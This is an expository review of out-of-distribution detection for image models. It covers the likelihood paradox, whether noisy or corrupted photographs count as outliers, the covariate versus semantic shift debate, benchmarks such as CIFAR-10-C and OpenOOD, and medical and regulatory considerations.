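# Whether noisy and corrupted inputs are out-of-distribution for generative models, and how detectors respond to them

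## Generative models, likelihood scores and corrupted inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system belongs with the system's training data. Engineers want this check because neural networks tend to give wrong answers with no sign of error. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random static to a classifier of handwritten digits, it picked a digit with 91% confidence on average. A detector in front of the classifier could have caught the static and passed it to a person. An input that a detector should catch is called an outlier, or out-of-distribution input. An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data.

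One way to build a detector is to train a generative model, which learns to imitate a dataset and can also score how probable a new input is. The detector treats inputs with low scores as outliers. Researchers disagree about whether it should also flag corrupted versions of familiar inputs, such as a photograph of a cat that is grainy, blurred, washed out or heavily compressed. Detectors respond strongly to some kinds of corruption and hardly at all to others.

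Suppose a model is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. It is then given a clean photograph of a house number from SVHN, a dataset of Google Street View images. Hardly anyone would object to flagging this photograph as out-of-distribution, since it fits none of the ten classes. Whether to flag a grainy photograph of a cat is disputed, because the image is degraded but its subject fits one of the classes.

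### From likelihood to detector

A generative model of the kind at issue assigns every possible image x a probability density p(x), its likelihood. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training images as high as possible, which amounts to pulling the model's distribution towards the real one. The likelihood of a single image is not itself a probability. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over a region of images, and in thousands of dimensions a region can have very high density and still be so small that almost no real image falls in it. (The typicality test, a rival score, starts from this gap.)

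Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension,

$$-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where D is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 32 × 32 pixels times three colour channels, or 3,072. Lower means more probable. A model that had learned nothing, and spread its probability evenly over the 256 brightness levels of every value, would score 8 on any image whatever.

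To turn this into a detector, one chooses a threshold and flags every image whose log-likelihood falls below it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to Christopher Bishop in 1994. The intuition is that a classifier probably had few training examples in regions of low density, so it has little basis for a reliable answer there. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also flags more good photographs.

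Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel, when they adopted the measure, explained the area as the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

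Figures below 50% are common in this subject and mean that the detector ranks images backwards. At 10%, the in-distribution image gets a more suspicious score than the outlier nine times out of ten. Reversing the score would turn that 10% into 90%, but only for that set of outliers, and whoever runs the detector does not know in advance which outliers will appear.

Computing an AUROC also requires deciding which images are outliers. Suppose a detector scores grainy and clean cat images exactly alike, for an AUROC of 50%. A researcher would consider this a failure if they count the grainy images as outliers, but the desired behaviour if they count them as in-distribution.

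### The model families

A normalizing flow passes an image x through a series of invertible steps to a code z = f(x) of the same size, and training pushes the codes towards a simple bell-curve distribution. Because every step is invertible, the likelihood is exact:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how likely the code is, and the second measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Glow is the usual example. Newer continuous flows replace the separate steps with one smooth transformation defined by a differential equation.

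An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. The image's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its pixels.

Variational autoencoders compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. They give a lower bound on the likelihood, whereas flows and autoregressive models compute it exactly.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into an image. Treating this process as a continuous flow makes it possible to compute a likelihood. Some detectors add noise to the input and measure how well the model restores it, instead of using the likelihood.

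### What "noisy input" can mean

"Noisy input" can mean several things that a detector may treat quite differently. One is pure noise, in which every pixel is an independent random value and there is no underlying image. Researchers have used it as a test outlier since at least Hendrycks and Gimpel. Flagging it is uncontroversial, and it is easy to detect by likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues report that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives pure noise 15.773 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for ordinary test photographs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports an AUROC of 100% on pure noise with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model.

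Unlike static, the grainy cat is a familiar image with noise added. The stronger the noise, the closer the image comes to static, so a detector's perfect score on static is poor evidence of how it will respond to a cat image with only light noise.

Images can also be damaged without any randomness, by processes such as blur, loss of contrast and JPEG compression. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine variation, whereas noise adds it. There is no particular reason to expect one score to react to both in the same way. Corruption is the general word for all such damage, random or not. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines common corruptions as perturbations that change how an image looks without changing its semantic content.

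Much of the evidence on corruption comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced fifteen corruptions in four groups, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), plus one extra corruption per group for validation, for a total of 19.

| Group | Main corruptions | Extra | What some of them imitate |
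|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle | Low light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur | A lens out of focus; a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter | Ice on the lens; changing daylight; rain or mud |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation | Poor lighting; enlarging a small image; lossy compression |

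*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) scores a detector separately on 95 test sets, one for each of 19 corruptions at five severities. Other papers pool the five severities of each corruption, which hides any difference between a faint blur and a heavy one. Severity 3 of one corruption also need not match severity 3 of another, because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, fog tends to hide what an object is more than a change of brightness does.

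The benchmark was built to test classifiers, and a good classifier still labels a grainy picture of a cat as "cat". Viviers and colleagues used the same images to test whether detectors would flag them. A system can do both, but a detector that rejects grainy images is of little use to a designer who has worked hard to make a classifier handle them.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The usual terms for this disagreement distinguish the image, x, from its correct label, y. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), stays fixed. Its example is a model trained on images of dogs sitting on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The grainy cat also fits the definition, because such images are rare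 in CIFAR-10 but "cat" is still the correct label.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs, or a house number shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in p(y|x), while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in p(y), the distribution of labels, but both definitions are meant to cover new classes.

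Yang and colleagues note that a shift in p(y) also shifts p(x). This matters for generative models because a model trained on images without labels models only p(x). For such a model, the grainy cat and the house number are both unfamiliar values of x, and the definition of likelihood does not distinguish damage from new content.

The boundary also breaks down when corruption is severe. With enough grain, nobody can recognize the cat, so p(y|x) has changed and the picture is approaching pure noise. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) calls SVHN "domain shift", a label that other authors keep for changes of style or setting, and uses "semantic shift" only for a filtered set of photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes.

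### The house-number result

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that likelihood can fail even in a case that was expected to be easy. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared its average scores on different datasets in bits per dimension, where lower scores mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10's training images scored 3.386 and its test images 3.464, but test images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that the model was not trained on, scored 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, SVHN's advantage over the CIFAR-10 test images is about 3,300 bits. A Glow model trained on SVHN scored the same SVHN test images at 2.057, so the CIFAR-10 model did nearly as well on house numbers as a model trained on them.

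The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause the gap. The same thing happened with PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and a model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN. Averaging five independently trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since SVHN scored higher throughout. The effect does not hold in reverse, however, because a model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood.

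Other groups found the same thing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich measured an AUROC of 15.8% for SVHN with the same PixelCNN++ that detected every image of pure noise. The problem has persisted through eight years of better models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern continuous flow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 10.5% for SVHN. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 98.0%.

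*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) traces the effect to a general preference for simple images. When Lu and colleagues added a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the SVHN photographs of house numbers, Glow scored them below CIFAR-10 rather than above it. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the reported change in pixel variance, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, fits a standard deviation of 0.0064 instead, which would be less than two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. At either strength the content of the pictures stayed the same, so a little noise affected Glow's scores more than the difference in content between the two datasets.

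This effect is now called the "likelihood paradox". It has prompted many proposed fixes, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five, including likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity and typicality tests. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still gives the paradox as the reason generative detectors do worse than dedicated discriminative ones, which learn to tell classes apart rather than model the images.

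### Four views of the grainy cat

In the house-number result, likelihood scores failed on a case where nearly everyone agrees about the right answer. Researchers hold four positions on whether the grainy cat is out-of-distribution, so there is no agreed answer against which to judge the scores.

- Viviers and colleagues treat the grainy cat as an outlier, because its image statistics differ from those of the training photographs and the difference may point to a faulty sensor.
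- Yang and colleagues take new content as the usual target of out-of-distribution detection, so that the house number is an outlier and the cat is a test of the classifier's robustness.
- Averly and Chao tie the answer to the system in use: a detector should flag the cat if the deployed classifier would get it wrong, and let it through otherwise.
- A fourth position denies that the question has an answer until somebody names the alternatives, meaning the other distributions from which the photograph might have come.

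## The case for treating corrupted inputs as outliers

Viviers and colleagues count a grainy photograph of a cat as an outlier because they take "out-of-distribution" literally. A trained generative model represents a distribution p, and a detector has to decide only whether a new image x came from p. A clean CIFAR-10 photograph did, but the same photograph with added grain came from a different process. It is an outlier even if people still see a cat in it and a classifier still labels it correctly, because neither changes where the pixel values came from.

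### Two ways to make the definition exact

A statistician would treat the question as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that x came from p. Before seeing x, the tester chooses a region A of image space that holds nearly all of p's probability,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}(x \in A) = 1 - \alpha,$$

and flags any x that falls outside A. With α set to 0.05, one ordinary photograph in twenty falls outside by chance. Thresholding the likelihood is the version of this test in which A contains the images of highest density. Many other regions also hold 95% of the probability, and p alone does not determine which one to use.

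Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, use a stricter definition. An image x is an outlier only if it lies outside the support of p, the set of images with p(x) > 0, which means the training distribution could never have produced it. A cat in a Halloween costume may be rare enough to fall outside A, but it is not an outlier under this definition if p could produce the picture at all. However, nobody knows the support of a real collection of photographs. To test detectors, Yoon and colleagues take their outliers from SVHN and a set of celebrity faces, which people already regard as foreign to CIFAR-10.

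### What noise does to a distribution

Suppose a faulty camera adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise is Gaussian, the noisy image y = x + ε has the density

$$q(y) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y - x;\, 0,\, \sigma^2 I)\, dx,$$

which is p smeared out in every direction. The variance of each pixel value rises by σ², so q differs from p for any σ above zero. However faint the noise, the noisy photograph comes from the wrong distribution.

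A geometric argument suggests that a single sample may be enough to tell noisy images from clean ones, which is not true of every pair of differing distributions. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. Photographs are a tiny share because their neighbouring pixels tend to match and their edges tend to continue. Theorists therefore often picture clean photographs as lying on a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the 3,072 of the space around it. Such a surface has zero volume. For a given x, the noisy image y has a probability density over the whole space, so with probability one it lands off the surface and therefore outside the support of the clean images.

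Noise also moves the image far from the surface. If the surface were flat and had 30 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step would push an image about √(3,072 − 30) ≈ 55 steps off it, and nearly always between 52 and 58. Hardly anyone would notice a one-step change in a pixel, but small contributions from 3,042 independent directions add up to a large distance that barely varies from one image to the next.

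Real photographs fit this picture only roughly, because cameras add noise of their own and training images therefore do not lie exactly on a surface. Researchers also train many flows on images with a random amount, up to one brightness step, added to every value, as Viviers and colleagues do with their detector, CovariateFlow. If camera noise has Gaussian tails, p is above zero everywhere, so under the support definition no image is an outlier, not even pure static. The hypothesis test still works because it requires only that p put very little probability near y, which makes it the better basis for treating corrupted inputs as outliers. Very faint noise may leave no trace in the input, since image files store brightness in whole steps and rounding removes noise much smaller than half a step.

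The geometric argument also depends on the corruption being random, so it does not cover blur or contrast loss, which may produce a plausible photograph. A washed-out picture of a horse can look like one taken on a hazy morning. A set of washed-out pictures varies less than p, so the distribution has changed, but a single picture may be unremarkable. Whether it falls outside A depends on how many hazy pictures the training set contains.

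### A definition based on fine detail

Viviers and colleagues propose a definition that reaches beyond noise and also separates corruption from new content. They split each image with a low-pass filter l, which keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine variation:

$$x_L = l(x), \qquad x_H = x - l(x).$$

The low-frequency part, x_L, is a slightly blurred copy of the image. The high-frequency part, x_H, holds what the blur took out, such as sharp edges, texture and grain. For the filter they use a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel, which worked best of the widths they tried. Writing P for the training images and P̂ for the new ones, they define covariate shift by

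$$P(x_H \mid x_L) \neq \hat{P}(x_H \mid x_L) \quad\text{while}\quad P(x_L) \approx \hat{P}(x_L).$$

Corruption leaves the coarse pictures unchanged but alters the fine detail that goes with a given coarse picture. In semantic shift, the coarse pictures change, and the relation between coarse and fine stays about the same.

Noise in real images depends on the signal, which is why x_H is conditioned on x_L. The coarse picture shows how bright each area is, so it helps predict how much grain that area should have. A failing sensor can disrupt that relation even when the scene is familiar.

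Independent noise fits the definition well, because the filter cancels most of it and only about 8% of the noise variance survives in x_L.

Contrast loss fits badly. It pulls every pixel towards the image's mean brightness m by some factor c, and because the filter is linear, the coarse and fine parts shrink together:

$$y = m + c\,(x - m) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; y_L = m + c\,(x_L - m), \quad y_H = c\,x_H.$$

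At c = 0.3 the coarse picture loses 70% of its brightness range, so the distribution of x_L changes. The relation between coarse and fine may change much less, because real photographs of hazy scenes also combine faint outlines with faint detail. Under the definition, contrast loss could then count as semantic shift, even though the image still shows a cat.

Whether blur fits the definition depends on its strength. A Gaussian blur of width s followed by the filter is equivalent to a single blur of width √(1 + s²). At s = 0.5, the combined width is 1.12 pixels, close to the filter's own width of 1, so x_L barely changes and the damage is confined to fine detail, as the definition requires. At s = 3, the combined width is 3.16 pixels, which also alters the coarse content of an image 32 pixels across.

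The definition also has a mathematical problem. An ideal Gaussian filter weakens fine detail without removing any of it completely, so with perfect arithmetic one could recover x from x_L. If two sets of images had exactly the same distribution of x_L, they would then have the same distribution of x, and covariate shift could never occur. The "≈" in the definition therefore has to allow some difference between the distributions of x_L, but the definition doesn't specify how much.

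Viviers and colleagues expect corruption to extend beyond fine detail. They write that a good method should respond to shifts in every frequency band, including contrast changes, and they test CovariateFlow on contrast loss and heavy blur as well as noise. It averaged an AUROC of 74.9% across the CIFAR-10 corruptions. Their definition fits noise and light blur well, but the rest of the benchmark only loosely. Flagging the grainy cat doesn't depend on this definition, because the hypothesis test requires only that the distribution of x has changed, at any frequency.

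### Faulty sensors and unrecorded artefacts

The practical argument for treating corrupted inputs as outliers is that they can be an early sign of failing equipment. Images from a failing sensor may grow grainier for weeks before any classifier makes a mistake, and a maintenance engineer would want to know as soon as the change begins. Viviers and colleagues, one of whom works at the medical equipment maker Philips, note that a change in image statistics can indicate system failure in some specialized imaging. They also object to Averly and Chao's proposal to tie detection to a particular classifier. Two classifiers running on the same images would then reject different ones, and a team that wanted to monitor image quality but had no reliable classifier would have no detector.

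In medicine, the fear is that a system will misdiagnose a patient without any warning. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the ways clinical images can depart from training data, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) list image quality as one of seven important factors. Their examples are blur, poor contrast and overexposure, which they attribute to operator error or poor equipment. They include image quality even though they start from a principle that seems to count against treating corrupted images as outliers, that a shift should matter only if it affects something relevant to the task. Under this principle, a system that recognizes objects should not treat a familiar object in front of a new background as an outlier.

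Hospitals can detect some changes without examining the image. If a file's metadata identify the scanner and the site, software can use them to detect a new machine. Metadata do not reveal other changes, such as ink marks and colour charts in photographs of skin lesions, which are the main examples in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026). A detector has to find these artefacts in the image itself.

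### When the image no longer supports an answer

Anthony and colleagues also reply to researchers who would reserve detection for new classes and expect classifiers to cope with everything else. They argue that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed. The possible diagnoses are unchanged, but an artefact has hidden, distorted or removed the visual cues that a diagnosis needs. A model may still give a confident answer, but it would be right only by coincidence. Because the information is missing, training the model to generalize to such images would be a mistake, and the system should reject them instead.

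This is a good argument for flagging severe damage but a weak one for flagging mild damage. A slightly grainy photo of a cat still contains all the information needed to recognize it. Anthony and colleagues accept that covariate shifts lie on a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that ruin the task, with no agreed boundary between them. An image that has lost its cues, such as one where heavy grain hides the cat, is also no longer a clear case of covariate shift.

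### Red ink and black ink

To test whether detectors catch such artefacts, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on images without them. The largest training set had 25,266 photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions, with no ink, rulers or colour charts. They measured how well detectors separated clean test photographs from those with ink or charts. They made seven benchmarks in total, including ones from chest X-rays and pictures of metal nuts and pills, and ran 40 detection methods on them in 3,795 configurations. They also labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact.

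Detection depended heavily on the artefact's colour. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features inside the classifier lie from those of the training images, had an AUROC 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink. Skin lesions are reddish brown, and most methods detected an artefact better when it resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to use. The paper names the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

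The proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot, and changes in ink colour tend to move the features along those directions (rank correlation 0.47). An ink that looks very different from a lesion can therefore score close to a clean image.

The figure for red ink is less reliable than it looks because only 22 photographs had red ink alone, against 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. Anthony and colleagues repeated everything with 25 random seeds, so the result does not depend on one lucky training run, but another 22 photographs might give a different gap. The recoloured colour charts make a better-controlled comparison. When red, orange and yellow charts were turned black, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 96.7% to 93.8%, an effect in the same direction but much smaller. In the X-ray experiment, they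 changed what the classifier had to look for. Bright squares pasted into the image were easier to detect than dark ones when the classifier was trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, but harder when it was trained on X-rays with darkened hearts.

Most of the 40 methods rely on the classifier and do not model the images, so the results are only indirect evidence about generative detectors. Only one method, a diffusion model, showed no drop in performance for dissimilar colours on any of the three skin-image comparisons. It scores an image by how accurately it can reconstruct the image.

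The missed artefacts lowered classification accuracy by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. That is a strong reason to flag them, but it does not show that the task had become ill-posed. Ink beside a mole can cause a classifier trained on photographs without ink to fail, even when a dermatologist can still see the whole mole. More varied training data might fix this kind of failure, but training cannot restore a cue that the ink has covered.

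### What regulators require

Anthony and colleagues write that recent US and EU guidance highlights the need for systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. The documents they cite are less specific. For the EU, they cite the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The adopted text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The article permits measures such as backup and fail-safe plans but contains no explicit duty to detect unfamiliar inputs. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closer, giving the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur or when the system is working outside predetermined boundaries.

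The EU AI Act does not specify whether a resilient system should stop when an image is grainy or classify the image correctly, so a manufacturer could choose either. A European technical standard on accuracy and robustness may give more detail, but it was still in development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued its own non-binding guide.

The American document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is also non-binding. It covers how makers of AI medical devices can get planned modifications approved in advance. The FDA issued a new version with the same purpose in August 2025. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) compare the American and European rules and find that both emphasize continuous monitoring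 of a system's performance in use. Their own recommendations include out-of-distribution detection as one of several ways for a system to signal that a prediction may be wrong. Regulators' concern with unexpected conditions fits the case for flagging corrupted images, but the rules do not define such images as outliers.

### Every photograph is new

Taken literally, the view that corrupted inputs are outliers might seem to make every new photograph an outlier, because each one differs a little from the training data in lighting, focus or grain.

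The test compares x with a distribution, not with individual training images, so a new photograph that is slightly darker than any in the training set can still lie well inside A. Viviers and colleagues assume a training set large enough to capture the normal variation in imaging conditions and aim to flag only what goes beyond it. A designer who expects a camera to work at dusk should include grainy photographs taken at dusk in the training set. The same grainy photograph of a cat can then be an outlier for one system and in-distribution for another, which supporters of this view can accept because they define outliers relative to p.

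The reply puts a heavy burden on whoever collects the data. Anthony and colleagues observe that in medicine, privacy rules and the difficulty of acquiring images often make it impractical to cover every artefact that occurs in practice. The training set will miss some harmless conditions, and the detector will flag them even where a robust classifier would have classified the images correctly. In a clinic, where a flag means that a doctor takes a second look, these extra flags may be acceptable if the detector also catches the dangerous conditions.

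Even including a condition in the training data may not stop a detector from flagging it. Suppose 1% of the training photographs are grainy, and these have the lowest likelihoods. A detector that flags the least likely 5% of images will flag all of them, even though the designer included them to mark grain as acceptable. Under the support definition, they would all pass. To make a likelihood test accept them, the designer has to include many more grainy photographs, set a separate threshold for them, or lower the common threshold and miss more real outliers.

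## The case for treating only new content as an outlier

Some researchers would reserve detection for new content. A detector that flags every grainy photograph loses correct answers, because a good classifier could have labelled many of those photographs. These researchers think the system should recognize a cat in a grainy photograph and send only new content, such as the house number, to a person.

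### From camera artefacts to label distributions

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) is an early statement of this view. It argues that a realistic system should be robust to changes such as camera and compression artefacts but should flag a change in what the object is. In its examples of useful detection, a naturalist uploads a picture of a species that the identification tool was not trained on, or a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data.

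What counts as content depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognizes objects, because the bed is still a bed. Ahmed and Courville think that wanting an object recognizer to be less certain in odd surroundings means wanting it to be biased.

They also objected to the usual tests. Low-level image statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 from house numbers or pure noise, so a high AUROC on these tests is poor evidence that a detector responds to content. They recommended holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the held-out one. The known and unknown images then come from the same collection and share most of its quirks. For a harder test, they took small groups of similar classes, such as six kinds of spider, from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs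 in 1,000 classes.

The survey by Yang and colleagues carries its definition of semantic shift over to outliers. A test distribution P′ is out-of-distribution if

$$P(Y) \neq P'(Y),$$

and the outliers' labels must not overlap with the training labels. Without the no-overlap condition, a test set with twice the usual share of cats would satisfy the formula without containing a single unfamiliar image. Adding grain to every photograph changes no labels, so P(Y) stays the same and no amount of grain can produce an outlier.

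The survey calls looking for grain sensory anomaly detection, and lists forgery detection and industrial inspection among its uses. Its disagreement with Viviers and colleagues is therefore partly about terminology. The survey also allows exceptions for game-playing agents, privacy-sensitive uses and high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a system may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data. For these cases it offers a looser definition, under which a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

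### The full-spectrum protocol

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), three of the survey's four authors, turned its definition into a test. They criticize earlier benchmarks for either leaving out corrupted and restyled images of known classes or treating them as outliers. Their protocol adds these images to the ordinary test images and counts both as in-distribution, which here means only that the images belong to a known class. Images from new classes are outliers, called "near" if they resemble the training images in style and "far" if they look quite different.

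| Benchmark | Training images | Shifted images that count as in-distribution | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST handwritten digits | SVHN house numbers, USPS digits | notMNIST, clothing | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, textures, scenes |
| Objects | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, clothing, textures, CIFAR-100-C |
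| COVID | Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | MNIST, CIFAR-10, textures, Tiny ImageNet |

Photographs of house numbers are outliers for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but they count as in-distribution for a model trained on handwritten digits, because a photographed 7 has the same content as a handwritten one.

The objects benchmark treats corrupted CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution and CIFAR-100 images with the same kinds of corruption as outliers. A detector that reacted only to corruption would score these two sets about the same. It would also score a grainy CIFAR-10 image of a cat as more anomalous than a clean CIFAR-100 photograph, which is the wrong ranking under this protocol.

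The X-ray benchmark is in tension with the survey's medical exception. It treats X-rays from other hospitals and machines as in-distribution, on the grounds that a diagnostic system needs to give reliable predictions for them.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added the protocol to a shared test platform that supports about 40 detection methods. The paper applies the protocol to ImageNet and to a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. The familiar images include 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, spread evenly over 15 corruptions and all five severities. They also include all 30,000 cartoons, paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and 10,000 newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. The outliers are the same as in the standard test, so any change in a detector's AUROC comes from the familiar images.

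The in-distribution set in the full ImageNet test includes 45,000 clean photographs. Corrupted images make up only about a tenth of the set, and renditions, such as cartoons, about a third. Most detectors' AUROC on near outliers falls by more than 10% under this protocol, but the renditions may account for more of the drop than the corrupted images do.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not flagging an image such as a blurry dog. A person labelling each picture as either "dog" or "car" would not call a blurry dog something unknown. And if the system declines to answer whenever the detector flags an image, the classifier's ability to handle blur goes unused.

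Their formal definition of out-of-distribution, however, does not clearly support the protocol. It requires a region of image–label pairs (x, y) that holds nearly all of the test distribution's probability and essentially none of the training distribution's. If clean photographs lie on a thin surface, the region off that surface meets this requirement for noisy images, so grainy photographs of cats are out-of-distribution. If the training distribution instead gives every possible image some density, the grainy photographs are in-distribution, and new classes are still outliers, but only because their labels have zero probability in training. The definition fits the protocol only under this second assumption.

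### Which benchmarks have kept it

Later work on classifiers has mostly kept the rule. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats any input without semantic shift as in-distribution, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports full-spectrum results on both ImageNet versions. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the same rule to ObjectNet, another set of shifted photographs of known classes. In medicine, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) has an in-distribution group for images from other devices and images with different amounts of smoke.

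*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule but criticizes how OpenOOD and others apply it. The usual test adds corrupted and restyled images to the in-distribution set but not to the outlier set, so it mixes the effect of appearance with the effect of content. The paper instead splits ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides, and applies the same split to corrupted and restyled images. For example, the dalmatian is a known class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is a new one. A corrupted dalmatian is therefore in-distribution and a corrupted Great Pyrenees is an outlier, which makes this a much fairer test of whether a detector responds to content.

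Not every paper treats only new content as an outlier. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures how well detectors pick out covariate-shifted images, as if these were outliers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which uses a diffusion model, treats covariate shift as one kind of out-of-distribution input and tries to identify which kind an input is, because a noisy image may call for a different response from other shifts. Zhang and colleagues say they left generative detectors out of OpenOOD v1.5 because they assume a classifier is present and because generative methods had not yet been shown to work on data as large as ImageNet.

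### Robust classifiers make poor corruption alarms

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a further argument against flagging mild corruption, at least with the detectors most people use. These detectors read a classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, but engineers design classifiers so that their outputs stay the same under mild changes. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which helps it recognize a cat anywhere in the picture. Training on altered copies of images has a similar purpose.

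Write f(x) for the classifier's output and T(x) for a corrupted copy of x. If the classifier is perfectly robust, then f(T(x)) = f(x), and any score s computed from the output satisfies

$$s(f(T(x))) = s(f(x)).$$

The detector's AUROC for corrupted against clean images is then 50%. Any improvement in the classifier's robustness pushes the AUROC towards that value, so the goal of robustness conflicts with the goal of detecting corrupted images.

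Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on outlier exposure, the technique that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018. The classifier trains on ordinary labelled images and on a second set of images that stand in for outliers, for which it should spread its confidence evenly over all classes. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u),$$

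where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and u gives each class the same probability, one tenth for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 and trained a ResNet-18, a standard small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The stand-in outliers were photographs from 597 other classes. They compared it with a ResNet-18 that had ordinary training, running each method with three random seeds.

Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new content, though not of MNIST digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, which was tested on CIFAR-10-C (averaged over 15 corruptions) and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other datasets with the same kinds of object. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so the drop means the classifier had become worse at telling the classes apart, not just less confident.

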